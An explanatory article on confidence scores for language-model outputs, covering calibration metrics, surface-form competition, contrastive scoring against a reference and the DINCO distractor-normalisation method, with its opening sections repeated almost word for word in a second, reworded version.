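# Contrastive measures of model confidence and their use in detecting unreliable or unsafe outputs

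## Confidence scores and what a comparison adds

A confidence score is a number assigned to a single output of an AI system, and it should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. People use these scores to decide which answers to show, which to send to a human checker and which to withhold. The scores are especially important for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their wrong answers usually read as fluently as their right ones.

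A contrastive score judges an output by comparison. It takes the output's value in the case of interest, takes a value from a reference case, and uses the difference or the ratio between them. The reference may be a rival answer, another model's score, or the same model's behaviour on a changed input. Researchers apply the idea to wrong and unsupported answers, and also to harmful requests, hijacked agents and deceptive statements. (Contrastive learning, a method of training models, is a separate subject.)

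### Three ways to get a number

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer s, made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, to a question x is the product of these:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. Answer probability is the oldest confidence score and takes the least computation, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not offer.

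Stated confidence, often called "verbalized" confidence, is the number a model writes when the prompt asks for a probability along with the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, studied a closely related measure called P(True). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, and offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". Like the first score, it is a token probability, but of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's own words.

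The last common score is agreement, or self-consistency. The experimenter samples many answers to the same question, with some randomness, and calculates the share that match the main answer. If seven out of ten match, the score is 0.7. Comparing strings is often enough to identify matches between short answers, while *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a small classifier to test whether two answers mean the same thing.

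Confidence in an answer differs from uncertainty about a question, although papers often conflate them. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) defines uncertainty, U(x), as a property of the question x alone, while confidence, C(x, s), also depends on the particular answer s. Suppose ten samples give "1912" six times and "1913" four times. The question has one uncertainty, usually measured by entropy (0.67 here; it would be zero if all ten agreed), but the two answers have different confidences, 0.6 and 0.4. Lin et al. found that confidence was the more reliable guide to whether a given response was right, as expected, because uncertainty is the same for every answer to a question.

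### Measuring whether a score works

A score can be good in two quite different ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and observed accuracy. Discrimination is how well the score ranks good outputs above bad ones, whatever its numerical scale. The usual measures are these:

| Measure | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether 80% confidence goes with 80% accuracy | 100 answers score 0.8 and 80 of them are right |
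| Discrimination | Whether good outputs score above bad ones | Right answers all score 0.52, wrong ones all 0.51: perfect ranking, poor calibration |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | The average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence | 50 answers at 0.9 are 80% right, 50 at 0.6 are 60% right: (0.10 + 0) / 2 = 0.05 |
| Brier score | The mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | One right and one wrong answer, both at 0.9: (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 |
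| AUROC | The chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.2: three of four pairs in order, so 0.75 |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | The share of bad cases caught when only a set share of good ones may trigger the alarm | A threshold flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 40 of 100 harmful ones: 40% recall at 1% |

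Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, higher for AUROC and recall. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing. In formulas, with cᵢ the confidence in answer i and zᵢ its outcome, and with the N answers sorted into bins S_b,

ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |accuracy(S_b) − mean confidence(S_b)|

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

ECE can make one model look better calibrated than another just because it is more accurate. If two models attach 0.9 to every output, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, even though neither model's confidence helps tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, generalize this case and show that the Brier score has the same flaw (0.33 against 0.17 in the example). When they compared pairs of real models, the one with the better raw calibration score was often the worse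 calibrated at matched accuracy.

AUROC does not reward a constant confidence score, since such a score cannot rank outputs. But it averages over all possible thresholds, while a monitor uses only one. For safety work, recall at a low false-positive rate is usually more informative, especially because real failures are rare and even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than there are failures.

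### How the plain scores fare

No common confidence score is best in every setting. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further samples reached 0.765 and 0.790. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Agreement did worse because sampling again often changes the phrasing without correcting the misconception. In four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, all three extra samples repeated the mistake.

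A far larger audit, Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), found similar results. It analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. In a smaller check of the newer Claude Opus 4.7 on 48 questions, agreement reached 80% on 88% of them, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Part of GPT-4.1's agreement depended on the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, the model's most frequent answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions.

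Stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models do better, but their stated confidence still changes with the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, it moved from one side of a 0.8 threshold to the other for between 4% and 9% of answers.

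P(True) also depends on its prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found its values poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but reasonably calibrated when it contained twenty. Performance on short-answer tasks improved significantly when the prompt also listed five of the model's own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them. Their largest models were well calibrated over a list of concrete options, but became much less accurate and worse calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one option. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model needs only the relative weight of the options to choose from a list. A plain confidence score requires the model to judge whether an answer is right on its own, which is harder.

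### What answer probability mixes together

Answer probability measures how likely a particular string of text is to come next, which depends on many factors besides whether the answer is right.

An answer's probability depends partly on its wording, because a model spreads its probability over every possible string and the different ways of putting the same idea share one total. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* and gave the standard examples. One question offers "Whirlpool bath", "Coffee cup", "Cup" and "Puddle" as things a person might submerge himself in. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but most of the probability for that idea goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. In another example, GPT-3 had to explain why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so a trivial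 change of detail made an equally good explanation about fifty times less probable.

A low top probability does not always mean that a model is uncertain. In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) point out that many outputs are acceptable in translation and summarization, so a model that does the task well may divide its probability among several good ones.

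Longer answers tend to score lower because each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one. The usual remedy, averaging the token log-probabilities instead of adding them, is unreliable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, averaging improved the Brier score of a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.582 to 0.427 but worsened that of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 0.228 to 0.269. A True/False self-check did better than both the summed and averaged scores on both models.

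The sum also includes tokens that hardly affect whether a reply answers the question. In an example from *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024), a model is asked what Neil Armstrong did on 20 July 1969, and its reply repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin. The tokens for those details count towards the score like any others.

Confidence scores also depend on how common the wording is. An unusual name starts with a low probability, which may stay low even when the question clearly points to that name, while a common name or stock phrase has a relatively high probability in any context.

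The probability a model assigns to a fixed answer depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets and computed a length-normalised probability for each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it. The mean score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, and the AUROC rose from 0.568, little better than guessing, to 0.757. Stated confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, which is better than answer probability after the bare question but worse than answer probability after the original prompt. I take this as a warning that comparisons of confidence scores may also depend on the preceding text.

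## Confidence scores and what a comparison adds

A confidence score is a number given to an AI system's output, and it should be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. People use these scores to decide which answers to show, which to send to a human checker and which to withhold. The scores are especially important for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one.

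A contrastive score judges an output by comparison. It takes the output's value in the case of interest, takes a value from a reference case, and uses the difference or the ratio between them. The reference may be a rival answer, another model's score, or the same model's behaviour on a changed input. Researchers apply the idea to wrong and unsupported answers, and also to harmful requests, hijacked agents and deceptive statements. (Contrastive learning, a method of training models, is a separate subject.)

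### Three ways to get a number

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer s, made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, to a question x is the product of these:

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Researchers mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean more probable text. Calculating answer probability takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not offer.

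A prompt can also ask the model to write a probability along with its answer. This number is called stated confidence, or often "verbalized" confidence. A related measure is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first answers the question. A second prompt then shows the question and the proposed answer, and offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)". P(True) is therefore also a token probability, but of a verdict on the answer rather than of the answer's own words.

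The last common score is agreement, or self-consistency. The experimenter randomly samples many answers to the same question and calculates the share that match the main answer, so seven matches out of ten give a score of 0.7. The experimenter also has to define a match. Comparing strings is often enough for short answers, while *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses a classifier that tests whether two answers mean the same thing.

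*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty, U(x), which depends only on the question, from confidence, C(x, s), which also depends on the particular answer. Papers often conflate the two. Suppose ten samples give "1912" six times and "1913" four times. The question has one uncertainty value, usually measured by entropy (0.67 here, or zero if all ten agreed), while the two answers have confidences of 0.6 and 0.4. Lin, Trivedi and Sun found confidence the more reliable guide to whether a given response was right, as one would expect, since the uncertainty score is the same for every response to a question.

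### Measuring whether a score works

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration or its discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches observed accuracy. Discrimination is how well the score ranks good outputs above bad ones, whatever its numerical scale.

| Measure | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether 80% confidence goes with 80% accuracy | 100 answers score 0.8 and 80 of them are right |
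| Discrimination | Whether good outputs score above bad ones | Right answers all score 0.52, wrong ones all 0.51: perfect ranking, poor calibration |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | The average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence | 50 answers at 0.9 are 80% right, 50 at 0.6 are 60% right: (0.10 + 0) / 2 = 0.05 |
| Brier score | The mean squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | One right and one wrong answer, both at 0.9: (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 |
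| AUROC | The chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one | Right answers at 0.9 and 0.6, wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.2: three of four pairs in order, so 0.75 |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | The share of bad cases caught when only a set share of good ones may trigger the alarm | A threshold flags 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 40 of 100 harmful ones: 40% recall at 1% |

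Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, higher for AUROC and recall. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing. In formulas, with cᵢ the confidence in answer i and zᵢ its outcome, and with the N answers sorted into bins S_b,

ECE = Σ_b (|S_b| / N) × |accuracy(S_b) − mean confidence(S_b)|

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

ECE can favour the more accurate of two models even when neither model's confidence helps to pick out its errors. If two models attach a confidence of 0.9 to everything they produce, one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30, and one that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through this case in general form and shows that the Brier score has the same flaw (0.33 against 0.17 in the example). When the paper compares pairs of real models at matched accuracy, the model with the better raw calibration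 is often the worse calibrated of the two.

AUROC does not reward a model for assigning the same high confidence to every output, because a constant score cannot rank them. But it averages over all thresholds, while a monitor operates at only one. For safety work, recall at a low false-positive rate is usually more informative, especially because real failures are rare and false alarms can easily outnumber them.

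### How the plain scores fare

No common confidence score is best in every setting. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered the same 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790. The exact figures are unreliable because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight. Agreement scored lower because sampling again often changes the phrasing without correcting the misconception. All three extra samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's.

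*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a far larger audit of 265,000 samples, which 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but in Ding's smaller check of Claude Opus 4.7 on 48 questions, agreement reached the 80% threshold on 88% of them, and 36% of those answers were still wrong. Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions.

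The confidence a model states can also be unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The larger models in the trivia test did much better, but their stated confidence still depended on how the request was phrased. When Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, the confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

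P(True) depends on its prompt too. Kadavath and colleagues found its values poorly calibrated and typically near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but reasonably calibrated when it had twenty. Performance on short-answer tasks also improved significantly when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Their largest model was well calibrated over a list of concrete options, but became much less accurate and worse calibrated when "none of the above" replaced one option. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model choosing from a list needs only the relative weight of the options. A plain confidence score requires the model to judge an answer on its own, which is harder.

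### What answer probability mixes together

The probability of an answer measures how likely that particular string of text is to come next. This depends on whether the answer is right, but also on many other things.

Wording is the best-studied irrelevant influence on confidence scores. A model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem. In one of its examples, a question asks what a person might submerge himself in and offers "Whirlpool bath", "Coffee cup", "Cup" and "Puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it loses probability to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. In another, GPT-3 had to complete a sentence on why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which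 made the second explanation some fifty times less probable, though it was equally good.

A low top probability does not necessarily mean that the model is uncertain. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) point out in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* that a model that does well at tasks such as translation and summarization may divide its probability among several good outputs.

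Longer answers tend to score lower because each added token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one. The usual remedy, averaging the token log-probabilities instead of adding them, is unreliable. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, averaging improved the Brier score of a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 0.582 to 0.427 but worsened that of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 0.228 to 0.269. On both models, a True/False self-check scored better than either the sum or the average.

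The sum also includes tokens that hardly affect whether a reply answers the question. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024), in *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood*, imagine a question about what Neil Armstrong did on 20 July 1969 and a reply that repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin. The tokens for the date and Aldrin's name count towards the score like any others.

Rarity also affects confidence scores. An unusual name starts with a low probability that may stay low even when the question clearly points to it, while a common name or stock phrase has a relatively high probability in any context.

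The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text that precedes it, even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four datasets and computed a length-normalised probability for each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it. With the original prompt instead of the bare question, the mean score rose from 0.149 to 0.732, and its AUROC rose from 0.568, little better than guessing, to 0.757. Stated confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, so it looked better than answer probability when the bare question was used and worse when the original prompt was used.

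### Subtracting a reference

Suppose that wording, length and rarity push the score about equally in some second situation, one where the thing of interest is absent. Then subtraction removes them. The general form is

score = f(output, case of interest) − λ × f(output, reference)

Here f is any measure of the output, most often its log-probability, and λ (lambda) sets how much of the reference to subtract. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain score. With λ = 1 and log-probabilities, the score is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the text is in one case than in the other.

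In an invented example, a model is asked who designed a certain bridge, and there are two candidate names, one common and one rare. With the question in the prompt, the common name has log-probability −1 and the rare name −5, which are probabilities of 37% and 0.7%. Without the question, the log-probabilities are −3 and −12. The question therefore raises the common name's log-probability by 2 and the rare name's by 7, making the common name about 7 times more probable and the rare name about 1,100 times more probable. With λ = 1, the rare name has the higher contrastive score, but with any λ below 4/9 the common name would still win.

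Converting a difference of 7 into a confidence requires fitting a conversion on outputs whose correctness is known, though the raw differences are enough for ranking outputs. The difference also measures how strongly the question points to a name, which doesn't guarantee that the name is right. If the question mentioned the rare name in passing, the name's probability would jump too, even if it were the wrong answer.

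Holtzman and colleagues developed the systematic form of this correction, which subtracts an answer's prior log-probability, though they note that the GPT-3 paper of 2020 had used something similar on three datasets. Their version divides the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a short neutral string such as "because" or "the answer is:". They used a neutral string because estimates with no context varied wildly, since the models had not been trained to produce isolated fragments. The corrected score was best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of 16 dataset splits, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

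A test of this explanation reversed the questions in one dataset, so that the model scored the same fixed sentence after each candidate and alternative wordings could not compete. As the theory predicts, raw probability, its length-averaged version and the corrected score then gave identical results, while a baseline that ignored the candidates stayed at 50%, the level of guessing. Evidence is weaker for the theory's other prediction, that the reversal should make raw probability more accurate. Accuracy improved in several of the smaller models, but in those with 2.7 billion parameters or more it either barely rose or fell slightly.

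On ARC-Easy, the simpler companion of ARC-Challenge, the correction lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers there are often stock phrases, which are probable in any context. If so, the prior probability helped identify the right answer, and subtracting it removed that information. Subtracting a reference removes whatever the two cases share, including useful information, so a λ between 0 and 1 is a compromise between removing too little and too much.

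Contrastive decoding is a related method that changes a model's answer but doesn't produce a score for how far to trust it. At each step, it takes a large model's log-probability for every candidate token, subtracts that of a smaller, weaker model, and picks a token with a high difference. It normally considers only tokens that are fairly probable under the large model, because otherwise it could pick a nonsensical token just because that token is even less probable under the small model.

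Scoring methods differ mainly in what they use as a reference for comparison. The most readily available reference is a competing answer to the same question. Another is a second model's score for the same text. Some methods score the same answer from the same model with and without the image or document that should support it, and the difference is called evidence gain. Others remove the user's request and check whether an agent would still have acted the same way. Guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe, allow a comparison between the two labels. The remaining methods compare a model's activations, the numbers in its layers as it processes text, for a statement and its negation or for honest and deceptive text.

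## Comparing an answer with rival answers

A model can generate rivals to its own answer for comparison. If it reports high confidence in two answers that cannot both be true, neither number is very informative. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Victor Wang and Elias Stengel-Eskin use this observation to build a score called Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO). A distractor is a plausible alternative to the model's answer.

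### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute much of the overconfidence of language models to suggestibility. When a model has little information about a topic, merely including a claim in the prompt raises the confidence it reports in that claim. In their example, a model that has learned nothing about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might report 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990. They add that this need not be irrational, since each prompt mentions a different year, and the mention itself could be weak evidence for that year.

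They model the bias as a multiplication. Let f(c) be the confidence that the model reports in claim c, and g(c) the confidence it would report without the bias. Then

f(c) = β × g(c)

They assume that β is about the same for all the rival answers to one question, since these depend on the same small body of knowledge. If the rivals exclude one another and cover every possibility, the values of g must add up to 1. The reported confidences, f, then add up to β, so dividing each one by their total, which is an estimate of the bias, removes it.

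The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that all the answers share the same β. A model with a firm misconception inflates its confidence in one answer and none of its rivals, so the total doesn't reveal the inflation. A model may also treat its own answers differently from other people's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests this by putting the same answer in either the model's message or the user's and asking for a confidence each time. DINCO's prompts should avoid most of this problem because they present both the main answer and the distractors as a "candidate answer" of no stated origin.

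To test the suggestibility hypothesis, Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the open model Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA. They obtained P(True) for each candidate in a separate prompt and added up the ten values, adjusting for duplicates, so each total could range from 0 to 10. If the hypothesis is right, the totals should be higher on questions the model gets wrong. If P(True) instead tracked whether the model knew the answer, the totals would be near 1 when it was right and near 0 when it was wrong. If the mistakes were mostly firm misconceptions, the totals would be similar in both cases.

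The mean and median totals were higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some wrong answers had totals near zero, but a long tail of others had high totals because the model accepted many incompatible answers at once. A substantial share of the right answers also had totals above 1, perhaps because some were educated guesses. The same tendency appeared with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, and with claims taken from generated biographies.

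The test treats a wrong answer as a sign of ignorance, which is only roughly true. It gives good evidence that the total is related to correctness, but weaker evidence that suggestibility is the cause, because a general tendency to say yes to plausible text could produce a similar pattern on obscure questions.

### From distractors to a score

DINCO has five steps:

1. Generate the main answer and several distractors. Beam search, which keeps a number of the most probable partial answers at each step, efficiently finds distinct answers that the model considers likely. If a provider offers only the top few token probabilities, the method restarts the answer at points where another token came close. If it offers none, a prompt asks the model for a list of candidates.
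2. Ask for the model's confidence in each candidate in a separate prompt. This can be P(True), which most of the experiments use, or a written percentage.
3. Weight the distractors. A small classifier estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another, and a distractor counts for less if it repeats other distractors or is compatible with the main answer.
4. Add the weighted confidences to the confidence in the main answer. If the total exceeds 1, divide the main answer's confidence by it.
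5. Average the result with self-consistency.

In formulas, with c₀ the main answer and c any distractor,

w_unique(c) = 1 / Σ P(c′ implies c), summed over all distractors c′

w_contra(c) = ½ × [P(c₀ contradicts c) + P(c contradicts c₀)]

β = max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × w_unique(c) × w_contra(c))

DINCO(c₀) = ½ × f(c₀)/β + ½ × agreement(c₀)

The sum in w_unique includes c itself, so a distractor without duplicates has a weight of about 1, and two distractors with the same meaning have about ½ each.

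In an example with invented figures, the model answers the birth-year question with 1980 and a confidence of 0.6. When asked separately about 1990 and 1985, it gives confidences of 0.6 and 0.5. The three years exclude one another, so all the weights are 1, the total is 1.7, and the normalised confidence is 0.6/1.7 = 0.35. If two of five answers, including the main one, are 1980, the agreement is 0.4 and the final score is 0.38.

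Now suppose the model is confidently wrong, giving 0.95 to a false year and 0.02 to each of two rivals. The total is 0.99, which is below the minimum of 1, so the confidence stays at 0.95. Dropping that minimum would not help, because it would raise the confidence to 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If every sample repeats the false year, the final average rises to 0.975. DINCO can lower a confidence only when the model also gives substantial confidence to some of the rivals or gives other answers when sampled again.

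An example from the paper shows how the weights work. A TriviaQA question asks what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with a confidence of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to "A bomb" and "A stash of drugs". It gave 0.99 to "A jar of pickles" and 1.00 to "A jar of pickled gherkins", and the uniqueness weights counted these as about half a rival each. "A secret weapon" received 0.97 but added only about 0.05 to the total, mostly because it is compatible with "A gun". The total was 5.91, which reduced the confidence in "A gun" to 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so DINCO gave a low score to an answer that many people would accept. The score is still fair, because the model was equally confident in "A bomb".

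The distractors can include the correct answer. When asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia, GPT-4.1 answered 2 and stated 100% confidence. It also stated 100% confidence in seven of the other nine numbers from 1 to 10, including the correct answer (3), and 80% in the remaining two. DINCO relies only on the inconsistency among these confidence scores, so it still lowers the normalised confidence in 2 to 0.10.

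The averaging in the last step combines two judgements that often disagree. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared the answer that Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate with the one that had the highest P(True), and the two matched on only 592 of 1,000 questions. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that a simple decoder could recover only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence from activations just before the answer began, against about 75% just after it ended. The earlier activations also had no causal role in the confidence the model stated. Stated confidence therefore seems to be a new judgement of the finished answer, separate from the process that generated it, so sampling can add information.

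### What DINCO improves

In the main experiments, every sampling method was allowed ten model calls, and DINCO used five for distractors and five for samples. In the table below, "normalised P(True)" is the result of step 4, before averaging.

| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
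| Self-consistency | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Answer probability | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO without token probabilities | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 |

For Qwen3-8B, DINCO improves both calibration and ranking, and both of its components contribute. More sampling would not have achieved the same result, because self-consistency hardly improved between 10 and 100 samples, and 100 samples took 7.6 times as much compute as DINCO. With the same number of calls, DINCO takes 32% more compute than self-consistency, or 10% more if the model judges each distractor in the same conversation that generated it.

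Part of the gain comes from reducing saturation, the tendency of confidence scores to pile up at a few values near the top, which limits the choice of thresholds. With plain P(True), so many of Qwen3-8B's answers had the maximum confidence that even the strictest usable threshold accepted 24% of the wrong ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured saturation by checking how often the scores for a pair of questions differed by more than 0.001. The scores differed by that much in 60.5% of pairs for P(True), 83.2% for self-consistency with 100 samples and 98.4% for DINCO. Random noise would also make scores distinct, so DINCO's higher percentage matters only because its AUROC is also better.

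The results for GPT-4.1 are more mixed. ECE falls from 0.547 to 0.089, but plain answer probability ranks answers slightly better than DINCO does, at 0.800 against 0.786. SimpleQA suits answer probability because its answers are short and have a standard form, such as a name or a date. The experiments on biographies, whose claims have no standard form, do not include answer probability.

Without token probabilities, DINCO must use written percentages and a prompted list of distractors, and its AUROC on SimpleQA drops to 0.605. That is below plain P(True) and well below self-consistency, which also needs no token probabilities and reached 0.750 with ten samples. Averaging in the normalised percentages therefore seems to have damaged the ranking. This may be because the model states nearly 100% for every candidate on most questions, as in the mufti example, so the division lowers all its scores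 without separating right answers from wrong ones. The gap was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an AUROC of 0.697 for this version of DINCO and 0.748 for self-consistency. For ranking answers from a model that offers no token probabilities, self-consistency is probably the better choice, at least on questions like these.

Replacing P(True) with written percentages does not always make DINCO much worse. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, using percentages throughout gave an ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.857, only a little worse than the original version.

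The results also vary with model size, though the improvement in calibration holds up across sizes more reliably than the improvement in ranking. For Qwen3-1.7B, normalised P(True) alone had an ECE of 0.084. Averaging it with self-consistency, which was badly overconfident on that model, raised the ECE to 0.177 but improved the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.835. For Qwen3-32B, DINCO lowered the ECE from 0.153 to 0.065, while its AUROC was 0.863, almost the same as the 0.862 for plain P(True).

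DINCO also works on longer texts, where it scores one claim at a time. It uses a separate prompt to generate a plausible but false version of each claim, and sampled biographies replace sampled answers. On biographies by Qwen3-8B, DINCO had an ECE of 0.076, compared with 0.433 for P(True), and an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.625. Self-consistency ranked the claims about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771, but had a higher ECE of 0.162.

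The overlap weights are essential. Without them, the normalised P(True) of Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.358, worse than the 0.240 of uncorrected P(True), and its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.778. Beam search often returns the main answer again in other words, and without the weights these rewordings count as rivals. A right answer then loses confidence merely because the model can phrase it in several ways. Averaging with self-consistency offsets part of this loss. The complete DINCO score had an ECE of 0.130 and an AUROC of 0.810 without the weights, compared with 0.097 and 0.879 with them. Four different classifiers gave similar results, so the choice of classifier seems unimportant.

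### Asking about the rivals together

Asking for several answers and their probabilities in one prompt would be simpler. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this with ten guesses per question, and it did poorly on Qwen3-8B, with an ECE of 0.341 and an AUROC of 0.604. They explain that a model given all the candidates together can use simple arithmetic to make the probabilities add up, which removes the inconsistency that would have been evidence of its uncertainty.

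Other work is more favorable to joint questions. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) asks a model for one probability distribution over all possible answers, with "None of the above" as an extra option. Removing that option made the scores much worse, especially for smaller models, because a model usually cannot list every alternative and has to put the remaining probability somewhere. The paper also tested dividing the numbers by their total instead of asking the model to make them add up. This sometimes improved calibration, but only on difficult tasks such as expert medical questions, and it reduced AUROC, most clearly on open-ended tasks. Dividing by the total therefore does not always help when the numbers come from a single prompt.

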